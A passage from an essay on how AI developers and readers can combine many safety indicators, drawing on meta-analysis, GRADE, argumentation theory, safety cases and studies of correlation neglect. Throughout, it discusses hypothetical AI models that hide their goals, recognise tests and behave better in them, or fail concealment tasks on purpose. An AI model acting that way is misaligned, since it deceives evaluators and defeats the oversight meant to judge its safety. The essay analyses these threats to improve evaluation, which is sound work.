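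The sign test would give a P value of 0.002 for the invented developer's ten favourable findings out of ten. But the coin-toss assumption comes from comparing two groups of patients, and most safety tests have no comparison group. An unsafe model might pass each test 90% of the time, in which case it would pass all ten 35% of the time. The findings also address different questions, because the staff survey is about what the model can do and the honesty test is about what it tends to do.

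The indicators also do not come from separate samples. McKenzie and Brennan allow each independent unit only one result, and ten tests of one model by one developer look more like ten outcomes from a single trial than ten trials. Read literally, this rule gives the developer one vote. That seems too strict for the months of real use, which involved different people and tasks, but about right for several tests that share a grader.

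The sign test works better for comparing a new model with its predecessor. If the two were equally good, each would be as likely to do better on any test, so a win on ten tests out of 12 would again give a P value of 0.039. The tests must still be independent. If the 12 tests are six pairs that always agree, the new model has won only five of six independent comparisons, and P is 0.22. Even a valid result would show only that the new model was better than the old one at something, not that either was safe.

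Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, recommend counting directions alone only when none of the studies allows an estimate of the effect's size. Several of the developer's findings have a size. "The model seldom lied" presumably began as a count of lies across some number of conversations, and the developer discarded that count by reporting only the direction.

### Why counting significant results fails

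An older method counts a study as showing an effect only if its result is statistically significant, usually with P below 0.05, and takes the most common category as the conclusion. McKenzie and Brennan call this unacceptable. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, and the method counts its inconclusive result as a failure to show benefit. Two trials could measure the same effect and be counted differently because one had more patients.

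The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that when reviewers count significant results, more evidence can lead to poorer decisions, as *Multivariate Meta-Analysis* (2008) recounts. Suppose a treatment works, each trial has a 30% chance of a significant result, and reviewers accept the treatment only if more than half the trials are significant. With normally distributed errors and the usual 5% threshold, each trial would have about a 92% chance of pointing in the right direction.

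| Number of trials | Chance that more than half are significant | Chance that more than half lean the right way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 92% |
| 5 | 16% | 99.6% |
| 15 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 1.7% | over 99.9% |

As trials accumulate, the share of significant ones settles near 30%. Because this is less than half, the reviewers become almost certain to reject a treatment that works. Viechtbauer (2016) notes that this failure occurs when the studies have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect.

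A developer makes the same mistake if it runs 25 independent audits, each with a 30% chance of detecting a certain fault, and concludes that the fault is absent because most of the audits found nothing. Even if the fault is real, only about seven or eight audits should find it, and it is very unlikely that more than half will.

Selecting significant results also exaggerates the size of effects. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a synthesis of research on whether people who understand their situation better also perform better. The synthesis gave a paper the top score if at least one of its results was significant. With the sample size and effect typical of this literature, a paper reporting three results has about an 80% chance of getting that score, and the chance is higher for papers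 with more results. The synthesis also averaged only the significant results, which left out about half of the 241 correlations and raised the mean from 0.29 to 0.46. A developer would be using the same scoring rule if it ran several honesty tests and counted honesty as a favourable indicator because the model did well on one.

### Arrows and reporting rules

An effect direction plot displays the directions without reducing them to one total. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) describes how to draw one. Reviewers first group each study's outcomes into domains, so that coughing and wheezing both come under respiratory health. A study gets an up or down arrow for a domain if at least 70% of its outcomes there point the same way, and a sideways arrow otherwise. Larger arrows stand for larger samples, and the colour of the row shows the quality of the study.

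Hilton Boon and Thomson redrew the plot for studies of warmer, more energy-efficient housing. Nine of ten studies found better housing conditions and one was unclear. For respiratory health, five studies found improvement, one found worsening and four were unclear.

A sign test has to leave out studies without a clear direction of effect. Hilton Boon and Thomson imagine a review of 20 studies in which eight are positive, one is negative and 11 have conflicting findings. The sign test uses only the first nine and gives a P value of 0.039, the same as for ten positive trials out of 12, although most of the studies reached no clear result. An effect direction plot would show all 20 studies, including the 11 with conflicting findings.

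The 70% threshold is a choice, and a different threshold can change the results. In a review of diet in pregnancy and children's cognitive development, 57% of the study-level results favoured a higher intake when the threshold was 50%. At 70%, only 43% did, and another 43% favoured neither side.

An effect direction plot, which uses arrows to mark the direction of each finding, would suit the developer's findings better than a tally. The domains don't have to share a common question, so honesty, capability and behaviour in real use could each have a column, with a row for each group that collected the data. Readers would see that most of the arrows were in the developer's own row. But the plot can't show that two arrows share a cause, or include tests that nobody reported.

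*Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about a third of reviews of health interventions do no meta-analysis, and that many of those don't explain how they reached their conclusions. Its nine-item reporting checklist covers how reviewers grouped the studies, what common measure they used, how they combined the results and which studies they gave priority. It also covers how they examined disagreement between studies, judged certainty and displayed the data, along with the findings and the limits of the method.

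Two of these rules would change an AI risk report. First, reviewers must disclose any departure from the groupings in their protocol, the plan they wrote before starting. Developers seldom publish such a plan, although they could commit to their indicators in advance. Second, the conclusion must match the question that the method can answer. Counting directions can support "there is evidence that the model is safe" but not "the risk is very low", which is a claim about size. McKenzie and Brennan warn that even writing "most studies found" is a form of vote counting, often an unintentional one.

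### How GRADE lowers and raises certainty

Reviewers also need to say how much to trust the combined result. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a scheme called GRADE for this. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Observational evidence usually starts at low, because the people who received a treatment may already have differed from those who did not.

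Assessors then look for five kinds of problem, each of which usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. *Rating the certainty in evidence in the absence of a single estimate* (Siedler, 2020) describes how to judge these problems without a pooled result. The right-hand column of the table applies them to AI.

| Reason to lower certainty | In medicine | In evidence about an AI model |
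| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | The people judging the outcome know who received the treatment | The developer marks its own model's tests |
| Inconsistency | Trials find very different effects | Tests are clean but real use produces incidents |
| Indirectness | The trials studied other patients, or a stand-in for the outcome that matters | The tests used simulated tasks or an earlier model |
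| Imprecision | Fewer than 400 events or participants, or intervals that include no effect | A survey of 16 staff |
| Publication bias | A few studies, all positive, or registered trials whose results never appeared | Ten favourable findings and no list of the tests the developer ran |

Publication bias occurs when favourable studies are published more often than unfavourable ones. Medical reviewers try to counter it by fully searching databases and trial registries. Nobody can do the same for AI safety tests, because most of them exist only in the developer's files. Hilton Boon and Thomson advise against using the sign test where reviewers suspect publication bias, because a few missing results can make a large difference. If the three trials of maternity care that reported no direction had all favoured other kinds of care, the count would have been ten out of 15 and P would have been about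 0.30.

Indirectness is probably the most serious of these problems for AI. A review of compression stockings on long flights faced a similar problem. Among 2,821 passengers in nine trials, nobody died or developed a clot in the lung, so the trials couldn't estimate the stockings' effect on either. They could measure clots without symptoms, which were about 90% rarer with stockings, and the reviewers rated that evidence as high certainty. But passengers mainly want to avoid dangerous clots, and for those the evidence is indirect. Tests of an AI model likewise measure minor misbehaviour, because catastrophes are too rare to count.

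Schünemann and colleagues add that assessors can sometimes rate evidence as highly certain when an event never occurs in a large enough sample. Zero cases among 2,821 people rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 940. That limit might be low enough for a passenger worried about a rare clot, but it is far above the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketched for catastrophic AI.

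Assessors can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases all work against the finding. The last condition could apply to unfavourable evidence about AI. If suspicion of being tested would normally improve a model's behaviour, misbehaviour in a test is more convincing evidence.

GRADE's starting levels don't fit AI evidence well. When researchers rerun a model after changing one thing it sees, they have much of the control that randomisation provides, so such experiments might deserve to start at high certainty. Staff surveys and clean deployment records are observational, so GRADE would start them at low. If the developer's ten findings start at low, marking them down for indirectness alone takes them to very low. Very low certainty doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, and a developer could publish a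 verdict of "very low risk, with very low certainty" without contradiction. Readers would probably find that less reassuring than "very low risk" alone.

### Regulators' weight-of-evidence methods

Environmental and food regulators have to combine evidence on different questions, such as animal experiments, chemical measurements and field surveys. They use weight-of-evidence methods. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published general guidance on these in 2017. Assessors group similar pieces of evidence into lines, weigh each line, and then combine the lines to reach a conclusion.

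Under EFSA's guidance, assessors consider three properties of evidence. Reliability is how correct the information is. Relevance is how much it would help answer the question if it were fully reliable. Consistency is how compatible the different contributions are. Relevance and reliability both affect a test's likelihood ratio, which stays low if there is a substantial chance that the test would clear any model.

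The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a similar guide for ecological assessments in 2016. Assessors use plus and minus signs to score each piece of evidence for relevance, strength and reliability. They then weigh all the pieces together, considering properties such as their number and diversity.

The signs are not meant to be added up, because an irrelevant test could then outscore a relevant one. Suppose a politeness test scores 0 for relevance, 3 for strength and 3 for reliability, while a test of deception scores 2, 1 and 2. The politeness test would total six points and the deception test five.

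These methods come closest to what a risk report has to do, since they work with different kinds of evidence. They still require a clearly stated question, a thorough search, and access to the underlying data so that assessors can judge its reliability. A developer's staff could have that access, but outside readers usually wouldn't. Assessors also have to be careful about treating consistency as support, since lines of evidence that share a flaw will agree too.

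### How often assessors agree

All these schemes leave much to judgment, so it matters whether different people reach the same rating. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, gave participants two training exercises and asked them to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. In two groups with different levels of experience, GRADE ratings had reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Mustafa and colleagues found them significantly more reliable than the overall impressions. Using four raters raised the figures to 0.84 and 0.79, but having raters reach a consensus didn't improve reliability.

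Agreement between reviewers can be much worse. When two reviewers applied GRADE to another large review, their agreement beyond chance was 0.84 for consistency but only 0.44 for overall quality and 0.18 for precision. They gave the same answer on directness in 41% of cases, which is discouraging for AI, where much depends on whether a test resembles real use. *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability* reports a randomised comparison that favoured CHIMERAS, a newer scheme, over GRADE, though the scheme's developers ran the comparison.

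I know of no comparable measurement for AI risk reports, but making one would take little effort. Several assessors could read the same evidence separately, grade each claim and publish their grades before discussing them. High agreement would show that the grades didn't depend on who assigned them, though the grades could still be wrong.

### Stegenga's impossibility argument

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that the trouble goes deeper than the faults of particular schemes. In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (2013), Stegenga adapted a famous result about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no rule for turning voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable conditions. Stegenga put kinds of evidence in place of voters and hypotheses in place of candidates. The conditions then become:

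- the rule works whatever rankings the evidence produces
- if every kind of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, so does the combined ranking
- the combined ranking of two hypotheses depends only on how each kind of evidence ranks those two
- no single kind of evidence always determines the result.

Majority voting shows how a rule can fail. Suppose three indicators rank the three explanations of a model's clean record, introduced earlier, as follows.

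| Indicator | Best supported | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model fails tests of concealment | No bad goals | Untested circumstances | Hidden goals |
| A minor incident occurs in real use | Untested circumstances | Hidden goals | No bad goals |
| The record is flawless in tests the model could recognise | Hidden goals | No bad goals | Untested circumstances |

Two of the three indicators favour "no bad goals" over "untested circumstances", two favour "untested circumstances" over "hidden goals", and two favour "hidden goals" over "no bad goals". Each option loses to one of the others, so a majority vote produces no winner.

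Aki Lehtinen replied, in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* (2013), that combining evidence differs from combining preferences in ways that matter, and that the theorem draws attention to the wrong issues. One difference is that evidence has strength as well as direction. Suppose the three findings have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 if the model has no bad goals, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 if it misbehaves only in untested circumstances, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 if it hides its goals. These figures, again invented, produce the rankings in the table. If the findings are conditionally independent, multiplying the probabilities for each explanation gives 0.072, 0.096 and 0.018. The combined ranking is therefore no longer circular, with misbehaviour only in untested circumstances the best supported explanation and hidden goals the worst.

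Some of the conditions are less reasonable for evidence than for elections. A single decisive experiment may justifiably outweigh everything else on a particular question, although it is harder to justify letting one kind of evidence win every time. Unanimity can also fail, as in the earlier example of a shared failure, where each of 22 passes favoured "safe" on its own but together they slightly favoured "unsafe". The theorem also needs at least three hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to a choice between just "safe" and "unsafe", although that choice doesn't distinguish a harmless model from one that merely has a clean record.

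I find the reply about strength convincing as a defence of combining evidence in general. It helps less when someone has only directional indicators, because they lack the strengths needed to avoid the circularity. Rough estimates of strength may be enough. In the example, hidden goals would still rank last even if a model that hides its goals were three times as likely to fail the concealment tests as assumed.

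## How reasons combine in argumentation theory and safety cases

Argumentation theorists study how reasons support conclusions in debate, law and computer models of reasoning. They start by asking which reasons depend on each other and which could support a conclusion alone, whereas researchers who synthesize evidence start with results and ask how to combine them.

Reasons are linked if the conclusion needs all of them. For example, a model's failure at concealment tasks supports the claim that it can't hide its aims, but only if the model was trying to succeed. If either premise is false, the other gives no support. Reasons are convergent if each supports the conclusion on its own, so if one is false, the others still support it.

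*Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2017) adds cumulative arguments, in which each reason adds some support. Its main example is Sherlock Holmes's inference that Dr Watson had come from Afghanistan. Watson's face was dark but his wrists were fair, so he had been in the tropics, but he could have been in much of Africa. He also looked like an army doctor and held his left arm stiffly, so he had probably been on a recent campaign. The two arguments together support Afghanistan better than either alone. Scholars use these terms inconsistently, and some call arguments "cumulative" that others call "convergent".

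Possin (2016) argues in *Conductive Arguments* that premises that look convergent are really linked to other, unstated premises. The invented developer's ten findings look convergent, but the honesty test, the specialists' search and the concealment tasks, for instance, all support a claim about real use only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it doesn't, none of the three supports the claim, even though they are listed as separate reasons.

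Developers can check for shared assumptions without using probabilities. They write down what must be true for each finding to count as evidence, then look for assumptions that appear more than once.

### Do reasons accrue?

Separate reasons for a conclusion accrue when they combine into a joint reason. The philosopher John Pollock denied in 1991 that this happens, though it seems obvious that it does. *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* (Verheij, 1995) recounts his thought experiment about a community whose members tend to confirm each other's statements only when those statements are made up. Two people's agreement is therefore no reason to believe something there, even though one person's word is.

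In probability theory, two pieces of evidence can each support a claim but together count against it. Suppose each of two speakers asserts a claim in 50% of the cases where it is true and 25% of those where it is false, but both assert it in 10% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. Learning only that one particular speaker asserted the claim doubles the odds that it is true, while learning that both did halves the original odds.

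Verheij considers this an exception that does not count against accrual in general, and illustrates accrual with an example from criminal law. John has robbed someone, which is a reason to punish him, but the judge decides not to because it is his first offence. The judge would decide the same way if John had only injured someone. But if John has done both, the judge might punish him despite his clean record. A system that compares arguments one pair at a time can't represent this, because the first-offence argument beats each of the others separately. Verheij's system therefore lets a group of arguments defeat another argument or group.

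Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* explains that Pollock's alternative to accrual was to treat a combination of reasons as a new reason with its own strength. Both approaches require someone to judge how strong the combination is, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. The paper also sets out three principles that any account of accrual should satisfy.

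Reasons can be weaker together than separately. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may mind the combination less than either alone, or even enjoy it. Knowing the strength of each reason is therefore not generally enough to calculate their combined strength.

When a combination of reasons applies, it replaces the individual reasons. If the runner decides that two days without exercise outweigh the combination of heat and rain, they can't then stay at home because of the rain alone, since that would ignore the heat. In the earlier example of two tests with a shared grader, a good politeness score reduced the likelihood ratio for safety from 7.4 to 6.3. A developer that knows both scores can't claim 7.4 by citing only the honesty score.

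Flawed reasons add nothing to the other reasons. If the window is wet because someone is cooking, the wetness is no longer a sign of rain and shouldn't count alongside the heat. Prakken also imagines four witnesses who support a claim and two who deny it. Two of the supporters conferred with each other, and one of the deniers has lied as a witness before. Removing these three leaves two witnesses for the claim and one against it.

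That last step is too severe for most evidence about AI. Two witnesses who conferred may still provide about as much evidence as one, and a survey with leading questions may provide some information. Prakken partly allows for this, since independent witnesses can restore the testimony of those who conferred, although the combination may still be weaker than if no one had conferred. A finding that turns out to be false should be discarded, but a weakness should usually just reduce the weight a finding gets.

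Prakken's account also assumes that any one of the reasons would be enough if nothing opposed it, which is a poor fit for safety indicators. A low number of complaints from early customers would not justify releasing a powerful model, even if there were no evidence against release, because the developer has to show that the model is safe.

*Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) removes some technical faults from the 2005 model. The earlier model required evaluating every combination of reasons separately, which means 1,023 combinations for ten findings. The new one collects the arguments for a conclusion that have survived criticism into a set and compares it with the set on the other side. It also lets statements reinforce a conclusion that each would prove if true, which the 2005 model didn't allow. For example, suppose one witness saw a suspect in an Amsterdam park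 at 9:00 and another saw the suspect at the city's central station at 10:30. In the 2019 model, the two statements reinforce the conclusion that the suspect was in Amsterdam that morning, because either witness could be wrong.

The later paper also defines the types of support by strength. Two arguments are convergent if together they are exactly as strong as either one alone, and cumulative if they are stronger together. By this definition, two tests that always fail together are convergent, and citing both makes a developer's case no stronger than citing one.

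### Weighing without a scale

Neither of Prakken's models determines which set of reasons is stronger, so the user has to supply a ranking. One of the 2019 examples is a Dutch bill on minimum sentences for repeat offenders, with three arguments for it and two against. Critics refute two of the arguments in favour, leaving one for the bill and two against. Prakken ranks the sets by size to keep the example simple, so the two arguments against the bill outweigh the one for it. In a real debate, people would also have to decide how much each argument matters.

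The philosopher Carl Wellman called such reasoning conductive in 1971. In one of his examples, the lawn needs cutting, but a parent should take a child to the cinema because the film is ideal for children and will be gone tomorrow. Wellman compared weighing the reasons to judging the weight of objects by hand, without a scale. The philosopher Trudy Govier proposed that a reason is strong if the general rule behind it has few exceptions. "It would cut social costs" is a weak reason to legalise a practice, because closing schools for the blind would also cut costs. Relief from unbearable pain is a stronger reason, because the rule behind it has fewer exceptions. Harald Wohlrapp objected that exceptions can't be counted, since their number depends on how one describes the situation.

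*Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) defends rough categories such as strong, moderate and weak, which a group can often agree on, but warns against turning them into numbers. The categories don't determine which scores to use, and the choice of scores can change which side wins. Suppose there are four strong reasons for a conclusion, and five moderate and five weak reasons against it. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the reasons against win by 15 to 12. If they score 10, 5 and 2, the reasons in favour win by 40 to 35. (The paper gives these two outcomes the wrong way round.)

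Sometimes the ranking alone determines the result. If each reason against a conclusion can be paired with a different, stronger reason for it, the reasons for the conclusion outweigh those against it under any scores that respect the ranking, provided that the reasons are independent and their weights can be added. Four strong reasons outweigh three moderate ones under any such scores. The earlier example has no such pairing in either direction, so its result depends on the scores.

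Indicators for a factual claim can be compared on a common scale, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, but nobody knows where most of them fall on it. A decision to release a model also involves benefits and harms, which the likelihood ratio does not measure. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh a delay in useful research against a small risk of disaster.

Possin doubts that conductive arguments are a distinct type. One objection is that the reasons for a conclusion can outweigh the reasons against it and still leave it improbable, for instance if the supporting reasons are weak and the opposing ones are weaker. In a risk report, favourable findings can likewise outweigh unfavourable ones without showing that risk is below a threshold.

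Possin also objects to adding a premise that says the reasons in favour outweigh those against. A sentence asserting that the reasons are sufficient won't help a reader who doesn't see why they are. That reader would need another sentence to explain why the added one is sufficient, and so on. A developer that writes "taken together, these findings outweigh our concerns" has reported its judgment without giving a further reason for it.

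In *Appeals to Considerations*, Hitchcock (2013) notes that weighing pros and cons is only one way to judge arguments that appeal to considerations. The philosopher Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which settle a question by ruling out other reasons instead of outweighing them. A rule against releasing a model while a known route to catastrophe is open would work this way, because no number of good test results could compensate for the open route.

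### Seven components that must all hold

A safety case shows readers which claims in an argument depend on which. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

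The chosen part of the safety case claims that if AI made a new type of cyberattack possible, people would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The claim that each step would finish on time needs evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, such as that a rehearsed shutdown shows what would happen in a real emergency. The argument also assumes that these three claims together are enough to establish the seven-day claim, so it has seven components, all of which must hold.

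If the seven components are independent and each holds with probability p, all seven hold with probability p⁷. For that to reach 95%, p must be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative values between 60% and 90% and got an overall confidence of about 17%. The complete safety case has many more components, so each would need an even higher probability to reach 95% overall.

Barrett and colleagues' other method adds up the chances that each component is false. If confidence in each of the seven components is 99.3%, each has a 0.7% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 7 × 0.7%, or about 5%, so overall confidence is at least about 95%. They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the limit holds without it, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

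Dependence has opposite effects on linked and convergent reasons. The table compares seven components that must all hold with two arguments of which only one needs to be sound. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

| How failures are related | All seven components hold, at 95% each | At least one of two arguments is sound, at 80% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 70% | 96% |
| Always occur together | 95% | 80% |
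| Never occur together | 65% | 100% |

Barrett and colleagues point out that detection, revision and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget. If so, they would tend to fail together, and multiplying their probabilities of success understates the probability that all three work. If a developer offers several arguments for one claim and those arguments share dependencies in the same way, multiplying their probabilities of failure as if they were independent overstates confidence in the claim.

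They leave open how much several arguments for a single claim would help. Suppose each of the seven components has two arguments behind it and holds if at least one of them is sound. In the best case, the two fail independently, and each argument needs to be only about 91.5% certain to give 95% confidence overall. But if one argument fails half the time when the other does, each must be about 98.5% certain, nearly as certain as a single argument would have to be. Littlewood and Wright's work on two-legged arguments is a reason to expect this kind of dependence.

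The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because stating another uncertain assumption lowers a developer's score even though the argument already depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest manually raising the score for cases with many small, well-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective. A low score for a detailed case is therefore hard to compare with a high score for a short one, which may omit uncertain assumptions.

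Somebody also has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber template was to be right. Between rounds, the copies saw a summary of one another's answers. They put seven of the doubts at between 62% and 73%. They gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and so get round the training meant to reveal its abilities. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, so the method is repeatable. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as a trusted measure of confidence.

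### Removing doubts instead of adding support

Eliminative argumentation starts from what could be wrong with a claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, drawing on Francis Bacon's idea that a theory gains support as its rivals are ruled out. Their example is the claim that a light will come on when someone presses the switch. One argument for the claim is that the light has always come on before. An eliminative argument lists the reasons it might not, such as a dead bulb, a power cut or a loose wire, and rules them out one at a time.

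A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. It can be a reason to think the claim is false, a reason to distrust the evidence, or a reason why the evidence, even if correct, would not support the claim. Confidence in a claim grows as defeaters are ruled out, so another hundred successful presses of a switch add little confidence that it is reliable if they leave the same doubts open.

Assurance 2.0 combines a positive argument with a search for defeaters. Investigators can refute a defeater or confirm it, in which case the developer must change the argument or the system. They can also accept a minor defeater as a residual doubt after assessing its risk. Until they do one of these, the claim the defeater affects and every claim above it, including the main one, count as unsupported. One unresolved defeater can therefore block the conclusion, however many favourable findings there are.

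Suppose the invented developer wanted to show that its new model is unlikely to cause serious harm through misalignment, but had published only five of its findings: the honesty test, the specialists' two-week search, the three months of internal use, the failed concealment tasks and the previous model's good behaviour. The table starts with the doubts.

| Doubt | What the five findings do about it |
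| --- | --- |
| The model often lies | The honesty test removes it, if the model behaves the same outside tests |
| Ordinary attempts to provoke the model produce serious harm | The specialists' search removes it, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents are common in everyday use | Three months of use remove it, if staff would have noticed them |
| The model recognises tests and behaves better in them | It remains |
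| The model failed the concealment tasks on purpose | It remains |
| Training gave the model aims that its predecessor lacked | It remains |
| The model causes serious harm only rarely | It remains |

The five findings remove doubts about frequent and open misbehaviour, but two of those doubts are removed only if the model did not recognise that it was being tested, which is still uncertain. The previous model's record removes none of the listed doubts, although it might make new aims seem less likely. Investigating test recognition would be more useful than running a sixth clean test, because it could remove that doubt and confirm that the two that depend on it are also removed.

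Counting the doubts removed would have the same problems as vote counting. Removing three of seven doubts doesn't imply a 43% chance of safety, since one remaining doubt may matter more than all the others. The developer could also improve the ratio by listing trivial doubts that are easy to remove, and the count leaves out any doubts that nobody thought of.

Barrett and colleagues take no position on whether refuting a defeater raises confidence above its original level or merely restores it. The answer depends on whether the original level already accounted for the defeater. Suppose a reader thinks a doubt about a claim has a 20% chance of being correct, and would be 40% confident in the claim if it were and 90% confident if it were not. The reader should be 80% confident in the claim, and refuting the doubt raises this to 90%. Someone who had never considered the doubt might have started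 at 90%, dropped to 80% on hearing it, and returned to 90% once it was refuted.

### Who looks for the doubts

Safety cases can fail when the people writing them already believe the conclusion. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that a careful safety case would have caught the fire risk. But the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such documents "risk cases".

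Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret what they find as supporting that conclusion. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues also worry that a developer trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill may unintentionally choose tests that are unlikely to bring the skill out. They recommend appointing challengers to find flaws. The team that writes the case first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company then look for further defeaters, followed by outsiders such as evaluation organisations and government agencies. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett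 and colleagues cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers discovered could launch by accident. The reviewers found the flaw partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

They compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and prosecution roughly cancel out. This works less well if one side controls the evidence. A prosecutor can call witnesses, while an outside challenger may see only what the developer provides. Opposite biases also don't help with a flaw that neither side thought of.

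Good challengers will raise more doubts than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues propose a priority score that adds the probability that a doubt is right to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. Because the score adds the two, a doubt with no effect on confidence can outrank one that would affect it. At an effort of 0.6, a doubt with a probability of 75% and a possible gain of 8 points scores 1.38, while one with a probability of 90% and no effect on confidence would score 1.5. Barrett and colleagues do recommend checking how much the ranking depends on the weights. Multiplying the probability that a doubt is right by the damage it would do to the argument, instead of adding, would avoid the problem.

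Having two challengers work separately would also give a rough estimate of how many doubts both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. If one challenger finds 12 serious doubts, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. If only 2 were the same, the estimate would be 60, with 40 still to find. The method assumes that the challengers search independently and that all the doubts are equally easy to find. Two people with the same training will tend to find the same doubts, which makes the estimate too low, so a developer should choose challengers with different backgrounds.

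## How people weigh many indicators without a model

After challengers have raised doubts and the developer has answered them, someone, usually a committee or one reader with a long document, still has to judge what the remaining evidence is worth. Psychologists and economists have studied how people make such judgments in tasks where the right answer is known. People often count repeated information as if it were new, which makes a long list of reasons too persuasive. They also tend to average the strength of reasons instead of adding it up, which makes a long list less persuasive than it should be.

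### One source heard four times

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number, such as how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group of 47 people saw these four estimates. Another group of 47 saw A's estimate and three messages from intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's.

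Both groups had the same information. If A's estimate was 100 and an intermediary reported 80, the other computer's estimate must have been 60. People in the second group could recover all four estimates this way and average them. If they simply averaged the four messages they saw, they would give A too much weight, because A affects every message:

¼ × [A + (A + B)/2 + (A + C)/2 + (A + D)/2] = ⅝A + ⅛(B + C + D).

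A would then count for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 meant handling the overlap correctly and 1 meant ignoring it completely. The median was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. A score of 0.68 corresponds to giving A about half the total weight. In two further groups of 47, tripling the stakes made almost no difference (the medians were 0.02 and 0.65), and people didn't improve over ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann also sorted the people who had seen overlapping messages into two types, and estimated that 17% handled the overlap almost correctly and 83% largely ignored it.

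Most of these people could do the arithmetic. The median fell to zero in a simpler version with fewer computers and messages. It fell to 0.02 when people alternated between overlapping and separate messages, which made the difference easier to notice. But trading with others didn't help. In an experimental asset market with 144 people in each condition, the median was 0.69 with overlapping messages and 0.04 without.

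The same neglect appears in investment decisions. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave people pairs of problems with the same attainable returns but different correlations between the assets. People should have chosen equivalent portfolios in each pair, but their choices differed greatly. In three experiments, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that investors who read a description of the probabilities neglected the correlation, while those who drew sample outcomes and saw which assets rose and fell together took it into account.

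Readers of AI risk reports have a harder task than the people in these experiments, who were told exactly how the messages overlapped. Anthropic's report, METR's review of it and a news article about both may all rest on the same measurement, but the shared source isn't labelled as it was in the experiments. A developer could help by tracing each finding back to the data, the grader and the assumptions behind it. The developer might also help by showing readers a sample of 20 deliberately misaligned models and marking which tests each one passed, instead of writing that two tests are "partly correlated".

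People also neglect evidence they don't see. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) ran experiments in which information was selected systematically, so participants could learn something from what was missing. Some fully corrected for the selection, but many stated exactly the belief they would have held if the missing information had not existed. A reader who made this mistake would take the invented developer's ten favourable findings at face value, even after learning that the developer had chosen them from twenty.

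### When more reasons persuade less

In *The dilution effect* (1981), the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley showed that irrelevant facts can weaken a judgment. For example, social work students who read a suspicious fact about a client thought him less likely to be a child abuser if they also read several irrelevant facts. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed their estimates. One possible explanation is that people assume a speaker wouldn't mention a fact unless it mattered.

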